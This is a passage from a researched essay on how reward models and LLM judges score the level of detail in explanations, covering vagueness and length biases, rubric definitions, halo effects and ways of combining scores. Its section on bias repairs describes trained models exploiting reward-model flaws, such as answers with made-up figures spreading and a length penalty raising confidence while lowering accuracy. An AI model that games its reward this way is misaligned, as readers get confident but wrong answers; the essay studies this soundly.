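Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between two answers with which answer won. Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 for reward-model preferences and −0.12 for human preferences. On average, reward models favored answers with more of a feature, while people weakly favored answers with less.

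The researchers looked for the cause in the Skywork collection, the preference data on which all four reward models had trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs where only one answer was a list, raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. They had chosen answers with jargon 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models seem to have enlarged. The researchers suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong, but the experiment doesn't test this.

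### What counted as vague

The result is narrower than its headline because the two versions of an answer differ in breadth and depth as well as in how far they commit to definite claims. To make an answer vaguer, GPT-4o was instructed to make it "more general and high-level" and to touch on a wider range of topics without enough detail. To undo this, it was instructed to be more precise and to go deeper into the single most relevant aspect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a reward model would score an answer that is general but exact, like the rule about cars on bends.

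Some of the reward models' apparent preference for vague answers may also be due to layout, since they strongly favoured lists. The paper prints one pair of answers in full outline, about how researchers have studied clarification questions. The specific answer is in prose and mentions the models BERT and GPT, while the vague one is a list under eight headings, such as "Ongoing Challenges".

The 100 questions for this feature came from one field. People wrote 78 of them about natural language processing, and the researchers generated the other 22 on similar topics. They chose scientific questions because vagueness is clearly a defect in a scientific answer. Someone who asks what to consider when buying a house may well want a broad overview, so preferring vague answers could be less of a mistake outside science.

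Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the task needed specialist knowledge, while paid participants recruited online judged the other four features. The researchers' agreement was the highest for any feature, at 85.7%, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. This suggests their verdicts were consistent, but they had designed the test and would almost certainly have recognised a vague answer.

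Agreement was only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three raters choosing at random would average 75% on this scale, or slightly less if they could also choose a tie, as these raters could. The majority's verdict on any single pair is therefore weak evidence for these two features, and even an excellent evaluator would have looked badly miscalibrated. The human skews are more reliable because they average over all the pairs, but with 100 pairs, a skew near 60% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

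### Broad claims and decorative numbers

Earlier, in 2024, Junsoo Park and colleagues, who built the OffsetBias training dataset, had described what looks like the opposite bias. This *concreteness bias* is a tendency to favour answers with concrete-looking details, such as figures.

An evaluator can favour both vagueness and concreteness, because the two biases show up in different comparisons. The vagueness test trades depth for breadth at about the same length, while a concreteness test adds particulars and keeps the rest of the answer fixed. For example, a reward model might give 0.3 points for each topic an answer mentions and 0.2 for each figure, without checking what either contributes. The detailed answer about the icy bend covers one topic and has three figures, so it scores 0.9. A vague answer that mentions the weather, the road surface, the tyres, the visibility, the signs and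 the driver's mood scores 1.8. Adding that the crash happened at 8.42 on a road built in 1987 raises its score to 2.2.

If a model scores vague answers above specific ones, and answers with irrelevant detail above plain ones, the two biases together favour an answer that is vague about the cause and exact about things that don't matter, rather than cancelling out.

The length test also mixed length with detail. The prompt asked GPT-4o to make the answer longer but change "nothing" else, which is nearly impossible. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence saying that exercise reduces stress and strengthens muscles adds jogging, "at least 30 minutes daily" and the hormone cortisol. Reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%. The models' length bias, as the paper calls it, may therefore be partly a preference for specific details.

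The Skywork collection includes the OffsetBias data, which is meant to stop evaluators from overrating specific details. That correction could conceivably push them towards vague answers, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### What LLM judges notice and what they count

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 50,013 existing pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, rather than artificial, rewritten pairs. They asked 21 LLM judges which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, breadth or humour. The judges answered every attribute question twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a judgement counted only if it was the same both times.

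One pair of answers explains why a second batch of pancakes browns faster than the first. The shorter answer is that the pan is already hot. The longer one covers residual heat, leftover batter or oil, and the type of pan. Eighteen of the 21 judges found the shorter answer more concise, and all 21 found that the longer one had more explanatory depth. The dataset labels the longer answer as preferred, but a judge could accept both descriptions and still choose either answer.

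Pairs of judges that disagreed about which answer was better still agreed on 85.9% of judgements about attributes such as specificity. This figure excludes two small models that tended to pick whichever answer came second. On one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B, but all 19 rated B more specific. The high agreement depends on discarding unstable judgements. On matched pairs without that filter, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% against 76.7%). When two judges both give stable judgements of which answer is more detailed, they nearly always agree, but often one judge's judgement is unstable.

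The study's figures on detail include two measures that are easy to confuse, accuracy and importance. Accuracy is how often the answer with more of an attribute is the one the dataset labels as better. Those labels come from people, AI models or a benchmark's designers, not from the 21 judges. Importance concerns the judges' own choices. Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each judge's overall verdict from its attribute judgements, with one weight per attribute. Importance is the average size of that weight, scaled so that the average over all 87 attributes is 1. It ignores the weight's sign, so a high value doesn't show whether judges reward or punish the attribute.

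| Attribute | Answer with more of it matches the dataset's label | Importance in judges' own verdicts | Agreement between judges who chose different winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.944 | 66.0% |
| Conciseness | 54.7% | 1.285 | 76.6% |
| Verbosity | 58.7% | 0.795 | 92.5% |
| Detail level | 63.5% | 0.648 | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 64.1% | 0.585 | 89.7% |
| Breadth | 64.7% | 0.383 | 90.8% |
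| Abstraction level | 56.6% | 0.311 | 75.7% |
| Depth | 64.7% | 0.271 | 89.6% |

The datasets' labels favour breadth and specificity about equally, as one would expect if both kinds of answer can look thorough. In the judges' own verdicts, correctness counts for far more than any measure of detail. This comparison may understate the influence of detail, because depth, specificity, breadth and detail level tend to rise and fall together, and a fitted formula can spread one influence thinly across overlapping predictors. None of the 87 attributes is called vagueness, so the study can't directly confirm or refute the earlier finding.

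The last column may matter more for anyone who grades explanations. Judges who chose different winners still agreed over 90% of the time about which answer had more detail, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate. So LLM judges recognize detail fairly reliably but have much more trouble telling whether the details are true.

The relationship between detail and quality also varies by dataset. In Nectar, where AI models supplied the preferences, choosing the more verbose answer matches the labels 79% of the time, and choosing the more concise one matches them 34% of the time. In the PPE Best-of-K benchmark, the figures are 27% and 78%. An evaluator fitted to one of these datasets would therefore learn nearly the opposite preference from an evaluator fitted to the other.

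### When the relevant detail is unpleasant

Evaluators may also mark down a detail for what it mentions. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of why social media posts are offensive. One post in their data says dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it. An explanation of the offence has to say that the joke relies on a stereotype linking certain racial groups with unemployment.

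Four language models wrote explanations of 30,899 posts at three levels of context. At the first level, the model received only the post. At the second, it also received human annotators' judgment of whether the post was offensive. At the third, it received the group the post targeted and the stereotype it implied. If richer context improves explanations, evaluators should score the third-level explanations highest.

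Two general reward models ranked the third-level explanation above the second-level one in only 23% and 28% of pairs, and LLM judges did so in 11%. The reward models' scores rose with inoffensive language (correlations of up to 0.45) and fell with negative sentiment (down to −0.43). Sanitised explanations scored 37% higher on average. Tone was much more weakly linked to the LLM judges' scores, so it explains less of their even lower rate.

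The evaluators were wrong only if the third-level explanations were better, and the human evidence for that is thin. Annotators ranked the explanations of 200 posts, and the researchers discarded many of the annotations for poor quality. For offensive posts, people preferred the third level to the second 59% of the time and the second to the first 48% of the time. They ranked all three levels in the expected order for 21% of offensive posts, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

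Vecchi and colleagues also trained a reward model, which ranked the third level above the second in 79% of pairs. Because they trained it on the assumed order, this result shows only that a reward model can learn to value this kind of detail, not that the detail improves an answer. The most cautious interpretation is that general reward models penalise a relevant detail when stating it requires unpleasant language. The experiment provides no evidence that they penalise detail in itself.

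### Training the bias out

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which means adding training examples in which one feature has been changed. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that raters had rejected. They then trained the models on the new pairs, with the original chosen answers still marked as better. For vagueness, they made 1,000 such pairs.

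Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness (95% confidence interval about 9 to 36) and by 17.1 points on jargon. It fell by 3.4 points on length, which is well within the margin of error. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy, but both changes could also be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

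Each feature had its own training run, and miscalibration on structure rose in the run that targeted structure, so the vagueness training did not cause it. The reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, so training that weakened it moved the models away from human preference. Another run, on length, jargon and vagueness together, cut vagueness miscalibration by 17.9 points.

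I trust the direction of the vagueness result more than its size. GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the test pairs, using the same instructions for adding vagueness, so the repaired model may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. Also, only the losing answers in the new training pairs are vague. A model could fit those pairs by marking down any broad answer, even one that is general and exact, and the test pairs would not expose this.

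Cao and colleagues tried a different way to correct LLM judges. They kept each judge's attribute judgements but fitted new weights to the labels of a target dataset. Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the gain comes from one benchmark whose pairs differ so much in style that style alone nearly predicts the label. Without that benchmark, the gain is about four points. The method needs few resources and makes a judge's priorities visible, but it can only move the judge towards the labels. Weights fitted to Nectar would probably favour verbose answers, because its labels do.

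### Where the pressure goes

Developers have tried harder to remove length bias than any other bias. Earlier methods separated length from quality inside the reward model, or adjusted for length when comparing finished systems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such repairs can appear to work while the trained model exploits a different bias.

The paper's argument depends on the difference between two sets of answers. Developers check a repaired reward model on a fixed set, which the paper calls the audit distribution. The language model trained on the reward then writes its own answers, which can look quite different. A typical repair estimates how much the score depends on length in the audit set and subtracts that amount. When developers check the same set again, the dependence on length is zero by construction, and the dependence on every other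 feature is unchanged. But training still pushes the language model toward high scores. If length and a confident tone both raised the score before the repair, training now pushes the model more strongly toward a confident tone.

As an example with hypothetical numbers, suppose a model at first gives a lean answer, a padded answer, and a short answer with made-up figures equally often. Under the training rule from earlier, with λ = 1, each answer's share after training is proportional to e raised to its score. The repair lowers the padded answer's score by two points.

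| Answer | Score before repair | Score after repair | Share if trained before repair | Share if trained after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean | 0 | 0 | 9% | 21% |
| Padded | 2 | 0 | 67% | 21% |
| Short with made-up figures | 1 | 1 | 24% | 58% |

The reward for made-up figures did not change, but the share of answers containing them more than doubled. If a lean answer is worth 1 to the reader, a padded one 0.5 and one with made-up figures 0, the average worth of an answer falls from 0.42 to 0.32. If the starting model instead writes made-up figures only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between lean and padded answers, the same repair leaves made-up figures in under 3% of answers, and average worth rises from 0.56 to 0.73. Checking the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish these cases, because the reward model is the same in both.

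Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which a repair gives identical results on the audit collection but four different results after training:

- quality improves and no other bias moves;
- quality improves even though another bias has shifted;
- another bias shifts and quality doesn't improve;
- quality falls without any such shift, because the repair went too far.

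No score computed on the audit collection can separate them, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in it. A second proof shows that comparing the answers of two models, one trained on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, can separate them. This comparison requires a measure of true quality and a list of features to watch, and it won't detect a shift to a feature that isn't on the list.

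They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reward that subtracted points for each token (a word or part of a word), repeating the training four times at each of three penalty strengths. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused these changes.

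Whether it did so by redirecting pressure is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the absence of hedges as a sign of confidence. But shorter answers also give a small model less room to work towards the right fact, and this alone might lower its accuracy. Either way, an evaluator that checked only for vagueness could have counted the result as progress, because answers without hedges make firmer claims, even though the answers to these questions were also wrong more often.

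The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the training experiment, although there was reason to think it might increase it. Across 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This correlation made it possible, but not certain, that penalizing length would encourage flattery.

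Two published fixes for length bias had mixed results when Lamparth and colleagues retested them on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several answers. On one set of questions, the first fix cut the average correlation between score and length, pooled across questions, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the fix. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 3.6 points for one reward model. The second fix still improved results for four of the five.

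A survey of 30 published works on repairing such biases found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve reported better results after training but didn't track a stated set of other features. The repairs may still have worked, and the standard of proof was the survey's own proposal.

The repair for vagueness has the same gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it on rewritten pairs and on RewardBench, both fixed collections, but did not train a language model on the repaired reward. A model trained that way might learn to make definite claims that it can support, or to supply figures even when it has no basis for them. Finding out would require training one and counting both the false details and the vague claims in its answers.

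## Asking a judge to grade the level of detail directly

When an evaluator only picks the better of two answers, its choice doesn't show whether the detail, the tone or the layout made the difference. The usual remedy is to define each quality that matters and have the judge score them separately. The landslide experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since people identified the irrelevant facts once the researchers asked about each fact.

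Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues used a typical version of the method in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026). They showed four language models a few labelled pictures of flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects, then asked each model to classify a new picture and explain its choice. The judge, a small version of GPT-5, received the new picture, the candidate labels, the model's answer and nine written scales from 1 to 5. An explanation scores 5 on the specificity scale if all the features it mentions are "precise, concrete, and non-generic", 4 if 67–99% are, 3 if 34–66% are, 2 if 1–33% are, and 1 if none are.

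### What the definitions catch

Studies can use the same word for different standards. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) graded GPT-3's explanations of whether one sentence follows from another, counting an explanation as specific if it went beyond restating the two sentences. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), people ranked explanations of why a model was uncertain about a claim, using criteria that included coverage and non-redundancy. The table compares these definitions with three from the picture study, where "textual groundedness" measures completeness.

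| Quality | What earns a good score | Does vagueness lower the score? | Does excess detail lower the score? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity (pictures) | Every feature mentioned is precise and particular to the case | Yes | No |
| Specificity (sentence pairs) | The explanation goes beyond restating the input | No | No |
| Conciseness (pictures) | Nothing could go without losing meaning | Only if it comes with filler | Filler and repetition do, but extra facts may not |
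| Textual groundedness (pictures) | Every relevant concept in the picture appears | Not if each concept gets a mention | No |
| Coverage (fact-checking) | All the input's important information appears | Not if each point gets a mention | No |
| Non-redundancy (fact-checking) | Nothing is irrelevant or repeated | No | Irrelevant detail does, but relevant detail that is too fine does not |

Because the specificity scale for pictures depends on the percentage of features that are precise, adding irrelevant details can raise the score. Suppose an answer about the icy bend says that conditions were poor and the driver was doing 60 km/h. One of its two features is precise, so it scores 3. If we add that the car was blue and the tree was a lime planted in 1931, three of the four features are precise and the score rises to 4. The general but exact answer about grip and speed gets the lowest mark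 because it includes nothing particular to this accident.

A judge using the conciseness scale might not penalise the padding either. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues define conciseness as conveying only necessary information, but the marks depend on how much text could be removed without losing meaning. Deleting the blue car loses some meaning, so a judge who took the scale literally could give the padded answer full marks. A judge scoring non-redundancy would penalise the blue car. The temperature of each tyre to a tenth of a degree is relevant and appears only once, so none of the six definitions clearly covers it.

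An explanation can also score high for conciseness while leaving out most of what matters. When the models had to explain their choices in formal logic, their explanations scored 4.94 for conciseness but only 2.31 for textual groundedness and 2.85 for specificity. Their plain-text explanations scored 4.81, 3.62 and 3.73, respectively.

Another scale in the picture study, *local discriminativeness*, is closer to the philosophers' idea of a difference-maker. It is the share of an explanation's features that separate the chosen label from the other candidates, so a feature that every candidate has lowers the score however precise it is. It correlated with whether the classification was right at 0.30 to 0.35 in three of the four explanation formats and at 0.21 in formal logic. For specificity, the correlations were about 0.13 to 0.18. A right answer doesn't guarantee a good explanation, but the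 results suggest that asking whether a detail rules out the alternatives is more informative than asking whether it is precise.

### One scale for too broad and too narrow

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, try to grade the level of abstraction itself. Their explanandum is a reward model's decision to score one answer above another. A specially trained language model proposes short explanations, such as that the winning answer "directly answers the question before providing additional context". An LLM judge then gives each set of explanations 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities, and the overall score is their average:

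- *contrastive selectivity*: whether the explanations describe real differences between the two answers;
- *scope calibration*: whether they do so at an appropriate level, without claiming a broader difference than the answers support;
- *directional fidelity*: whether they make clear which answer has more of the behaviour.

On the scope scale, a set of explanations gets 1 if at least one is somewhat overgeneralised or overly narrow, and 0 if most of them substantially overstate or understate the difference. For example, one question in the data was why cattle can fly, and the winning answer opened by saying that they can't. "The answer is clearer" would be too broad an explanation of its higher score, and "the answer starts with the word 'cattle'" would be too narrow. Either would probably reduce the scope score to 1, so a developer who saw only the score wouldn't know whether to make the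 explainer more specific or more general. The scale also doesn't define "appropriate", which leaves much of the standard to the judge.

For explanations of one reward model, the judge gave a trained explainer an average of 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.29 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity. But the judge saw only the two answers and the explanations, without the reward model's scores, so it could assess whether an explanation fitted the texts at a suitable level of abstraction, but not whether the reward model had responded to the behaviour described.

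He and colleagues tested that separately by adding the behaviour to the losing answer and removing it from the winning one. Only 48% of the same explainer's explanations correctly predicted the change in score both times. Clumsy edits may have caused some failures, but the gap shows that a high quality score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### The reader as part of the standard

The right level of detail also depends on the reader. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten language models explain 2,194 concepts, once for the general public and once for experts. Two LLM judges scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on five principles chosen for its audience. Only accuracy was common to both sets. The judges scored conciseness only in explanations for the public and depth only in those for experts.

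Here is an example explanation: "Burnout is exhaustion that builds up when stress at work goes on too long. It's like a phone that never gets a full charge. Proper breaks and a lighter workload can help." The scores below are illustrative.

| For the public | Score | For experts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 4 | Accuracy | 4 |
| Accessibility: everyday language | 5 | Terminology: professional vocabulary | 1 |
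| Conciseness | 5 | Depth: thorough and nuanced analysis | 1 |
| Demonstration: analogies, stories or examples | 4 | Critique: limitations and controversies | 1 |
| Utility: practical advice | 4 | Substantiation: references to research | 1 |
| Average | 4.4 | Average | 1.6 |

With a pass mark of 3, the explanation passes easily for the public but fails for experts. An expert might expect it to distinguish exhaustion from cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment, explain how researchers measure them, and discuss whether burnout is distinct from depression. Adding all this, with references, would raise the average score for experts but lower the average for the public.

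The two lists reflect the researchers' view of what each audience needs. Human annotators used the same principles to check the judges' verdicts, so agreement between annotators and judges suggests that the judges apply the principles much as people do. It doesn't show that the public learns more from explanations with high scores.

Accuracy scores were also lower for definitions written for experts, falling from 4.72 to 3.41 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 4.73 to 3.72 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models make more factual errors when writing for experts, which is plausible because specific claims are more likely to be false. However, the judges measured accuracy against definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary, so an expert definition that rightly departed from these could have lost marks too.

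How much detail an explanation needs also depends on how difficult the case is. In the study of sentence pairs, one of the researchers graded a sample of GPT-3's explanations and found fewer than 40% of them specific. But an unspecific explanation can be good enough when the case is easy. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter in the first sentence and sick of summer in the second. A person who labelled the pair a contradiction explained that the first sentence is about winter, not summer. That does little more than restate the sentences, but a reader who sees the point needs nothing else, so demanding more specificity would only add padding.

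Another person chose the same label for a different reason, inferring that someone who hates winter because everything looks dead probably loves summer. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe found such differences in about 13% of their pairs. These differences are a problem for any coverage score, because it depends on a single list of points that an explanation should include. A judge with one reason in mind could mark down an explanation that gives the other.

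### Agreement with human raters

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues checked their judge by having three researchers score 192 of the picture explanations, with two of them scoring each one. For specificity, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human average was 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For conciseness it was 0.50, even though the judge's scores were on average 0.2 points away from the human ones.

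Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to a ceiling effect. Nearly every explanation scored close to 5 for conciseness, so there was little to rank. This is reasonable, but it means the check can't show whether the judge would notice excess detail, because the models had instructions to keep their explanations brief and there was little excess to find.

The choice of judge affected the scores too. A second judge, from the Qwen family, gave specificity scores that had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the first judge's. When the researchers also showed the Qwen judge the labelled example pictures, its new conciseness scores correlated at only 0.32 with its old ones, although the pictures are irrelevant to whether a text is wordy. The ceiling effect probably explains part of this as well.

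In the well-being study, judges and human annotators agreed more about explanations for the public than about those for experts. They also agreed more about the strongest and weakest models than about those in between. The researchers averaged the principles together before measuring agreement, so the results don't show whether the judges were reliable on conciseness or depth alone.

Human rankings can be an unreliable standard. Sun and colleagues recruited 12 people online, each of whom ranked three explanations for each of ten claims. One came from an ordinary prompt, and the other two came from versions of CLUE, a method that directs the model to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and 12 of the 20 values were below 0.02.

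These values are hard to interpret. With three people per claim, even random rankings would give an average W of about 0.33, so the calculation probably pooled rankings of different claims. If so, low values could mean that people disagreed or that no method was consistently the best.

Sun and colleagues report that people ranked CLUE's explanations first about twice as often as the ordinary prompt's. But the figures appear to combine both versions of CLUE, which supplied two of the three explanations, so random ranking would have produced the same ratio. CLUE took 72% of first places for coverage, 76% for non-redundancy and 68% for overall quality, compared with 67% expected by chance. With 120 rankings, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so only the non-redundancy result differs from chance by more than the margin of error, and only slightly.

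The study also measured coverage and excess automatically. CLUE selects three pairs of phrases from the claim and the evidence that seem to have influenced the model. Coverage is the share of these three pairs that the explanation mentions, and excess is the share of the pairs it mentions that are not among the three. If an explanation mentions four pairs and two are among the three, its coverage is 2/3 and its excess is 1/2.

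On health claims, the version of CLUE with stronger guidance did better on both automatic measures (coverage 0.44 against 0.33, and excess 0.53 against 0.68), but people ranked it slightly lower for both coverage and non-redundancy. An explanation gets no credit on these measures for an important point that CLUE failed to select, and Sun and colleagues suggest this may be why people preferred the other version.

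### One impression behind several scores

A rater who likes an explanation may score it highly on every quality, however the qualities are defined. This halo effect would make separate scores largely pointless. Coverage and non-redundancy should often conflict, since adding material improves coverage but risks redundancy. Yet in the fact-checking study, CLUE's share of first places was between 72% and 76% on all four specific criteria. A halo effect could explain the similarity, but so could nearly random rankings.

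RewardExplainer's results raise the same suspicion. The explainer that averaged 1.65 scored 1.64 for selectivity, 1.65 for scope and 1.67 for direction. Across the 21 published combinations of explainer and reward model that don't use the fixed list, the average scores for selectivity and scope correlate at 0.99. This overstates how closely the scores for individual explanations match, because averaging removes most of the noise. Better training could also have improved all three qualities at once. Either way, the scope score adds almost nothing to the comparison between these explainers.

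But the scores don't always move together. The fixed-list method scored 1.06 for scope but only 0.69 for selectivity and 0.49 for direction, perhaps because a bare word like "clarity" doesn't indicate which answer has more of it. The picture judge also gave formal logic high marks for conciseness and low marks for specificity. So LLM judges can separate qualities when the differences are large. A more direct test for a halo effect would be to add one true but irrelevant fact to an explanation and see whether its accuracy or coverage scores change.

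### Judges that grade their relatives

LLM judges may also favour text that resembles their own. In the well-being study, the judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and the models they graded included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 did best for the public, winning 88.9% of its comparisons with a baseline model, but o4-mini did best for experts, with 91.5%. If one judge chose a model's explanation and the other chose the baseline's, the result was a tie, so a judge that favoured its own model family could not override the other. The scores from 1 to 5 were less protected from this bias because they were the average of the two judges' scores.

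Self-preference is less of a concern in the picture study, whose main judge came from OpenAI and graded no OpenAI models. He et al. also used an OpenAI judge, but it gave OpenAI's GPT-4o lower scores than the fully trained explainers, which were built on Qwen and Google's Gemma models. Simple favouritism would have produced the opposite result. However, GPT-4o wrote the examples used in the first stage of the explainers' training, so the judge may still have favoured a familiar style. Using a judge from an unrelated developer is an easy precaution, but it can't remove a bias that judges from different developers share, such as the preference for vague answers.

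## One score or several: what is lost when qualities are combined

A judge that grades explanations separately for specificity, conciseness and accuracy gives each one three scores. To pick the best of ten explanations, or to train a model on the grades, a developer usually has to combine the three scores into one. A rule for doing this is called a *scalarisation*. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) give the standard form in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. The reward model assigns each response a list of scores, a function combines the list into a single number, and the response with the higher number is preferred. The function is often a weighted sum, which is also how most rubrics combine their criteria.

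### Three rules for combining two scores

Suppose an evaluator scores each explanation from 0 to 1 for generality (g) and for detail (d). Three simple ways to combine the scores are:

- the weighted sum, w·g + (1 − w)·d, where w is the weight on generality and lies between 0 and 1;
- the minimum, min(g, d), which is whichever score is lower;
- the product, g·d.

Explanation A gives a general law but almost no detail about the case at hand. Explanation B describes the case in great detail but applies to almost nothing else. Explanation C is moderately general and moderately detailed.

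| Explanation | Generality | Detail | Equal-weight sum | Minimum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Equal weights rate A and B alike and put C last. No value of w puts C first. C always scores 0.45, while A scores 0.1 + 0.8w, which is higher when w is above 0.4375, and B scores 0.9 − 0.8w, which is higher when w is below 0.5625. Every w meets at least one of these conditions. Negative weights on both qualities would put C first, but only by rewarding explanations for having less of each. The minimum and the product both put C first, as does the F1 score, the usual way of combining precision and recall.

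The reason is easier to see on a chart of generality against detail. The point halfway between A and B is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both qualities. A weighted sum gives that point the average of A's and B's scores, so A or B must also score higher than C. In general, an answer can come first or joint first under some set of non-negative weights only if no mixture of the other answers beats it on every quality. C fails this condition even though neither A nor B beats it on both qualities. If C scored 0.55 on each quality, it would come first for any w between 0.4375 and 0.5625.

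But the halfway point between A and B represents a writer who produces each half the time, and every reader of that writer gets a lopsided explanation. A developer who uses the minimum can still make this mistake by averaging across explanations first. A model that alternates between A and B averages 0.5 for generality and 0.5 for detail. The minimum of those averages is 0.5, so the model seems to beat one that always writes C. Taking the minimum for each explanation and then averaging gives 0.1 for the alternating model and 0.45 for the model that always writes C.

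The choice of rule can change what a trained model writes. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often and is trained according to the earlier formula with λ = 0.1. It would then write C 23% of the time if trained on the equal-weight sum, 61% if trained on the product, and 94% if trained on the minimum.

C may not be the best explanation for every reader. A physics student may want A, and an insurance agent may want B. The minimum and the product suit a reader who needs both qualities, but each has defects. The minimum ignores improvements in any quality but the weakest, so an explanation with 0.45 for generality and 0.95 for detail scores no better than C. The product depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, an explanation with scores of 1 and 5 gets a product of 5 and beats one with two 2s, which gets 4. If we relabel the same scale 0 to 4, the products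 become 0 and 1, and the order reverses.

A more serious problem for explanations is that none of the three rules can mark one down for being too detailed. With positive weights, a higher detail score raises the weighted sum, and it never lowers the minimum or the product. A developer could first convert the detail score into a measure of how close the explanation comes to the level of detail the reader needs, but someone would have to know that level already, because no combining rule can supply it.

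### Is a single number enough?

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about single-number rewards on a much larger scale. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. If they are right, an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise its reward could develop perception, language, social intelligence and the ability to generalise. Silver and colleagues contrast this with the view that each ability needs its own objective.

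*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes the assumption that the reward can be a single number and argues for rewards with several explicit objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) applies the argument to aligned AGI, which is artificial intelligence that is as broad as a person's and acts as people want it to.

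The example of A, B and C is an argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't support Vamplew's case against scalar rewards, because the minimum is also a single number and it ranks C first. More generally, if a developer can rank all the explanations in a set by preference, a single score can reproduce that ranking.

A better argument for keeping the scores separate is that combining them fixes their relative importance in advance. If the developer later learns that readers want more detail, they only have to change the weights on the separate scores, but a model already trained on the old total needs more training.

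Combining the preferences of different readers also loses information. Suppose half of the raters are students who rank explanation A first, C second and B last, and the other half are insurance agents who rank them in the opposite order. Every pair of explanations splits the raters 50–50, so a reward model fitted to their choices gives all three the same score, although each rater had a definite order. Several scores would help, but so would giving the reward model the reader's group as an input. It could then learn a separate order for each group and still return a single score.

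Anyone grading explanations can benefit from separating three claims that people often confuse: that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluator should report them, and that training needs more than one number.

Most people would agree that quality has several dimensions. The vague answer and the padded answer about the icy bend both fail, but fixing them would take different advice.

The case for reporting each dimension separately is also fairly strong, at least when a person will read the results. A and B both score 0.5 under equal weights, so a developer who sees only that figure can't tell which one needs more detail. The case is weaker if a halo effect drives all the scores.

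Neither of these claims implies that training needs more than one number. An optimiser that makes one response more likely at the expense of another needs a rule for which is better. Developers can postpone that choice, for example by training one model for each set of weights, but someone still has to make it before a reader gets an answer. The attribute-based reward models discussed below also combine their scores into one number before comparing answers, so their results can't show that training needs several.

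### What HelpSteer and ArmoRM measured

HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset, is one of the best-known attempts to rate attributes separately. Each response has ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the definitions of these attributes, and complexity and verbosity sound like measures of detail.

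The complexity scale measures how much education a reader needs to understand a response. A response gets 0 if children can understand it, 2 if people who have finished high school probably can, and 4 if an expert could have written it. The general answer about grip and speed would score higher than "Ice, taken at 60 km/h", even though the short answer is more specific to the accident.

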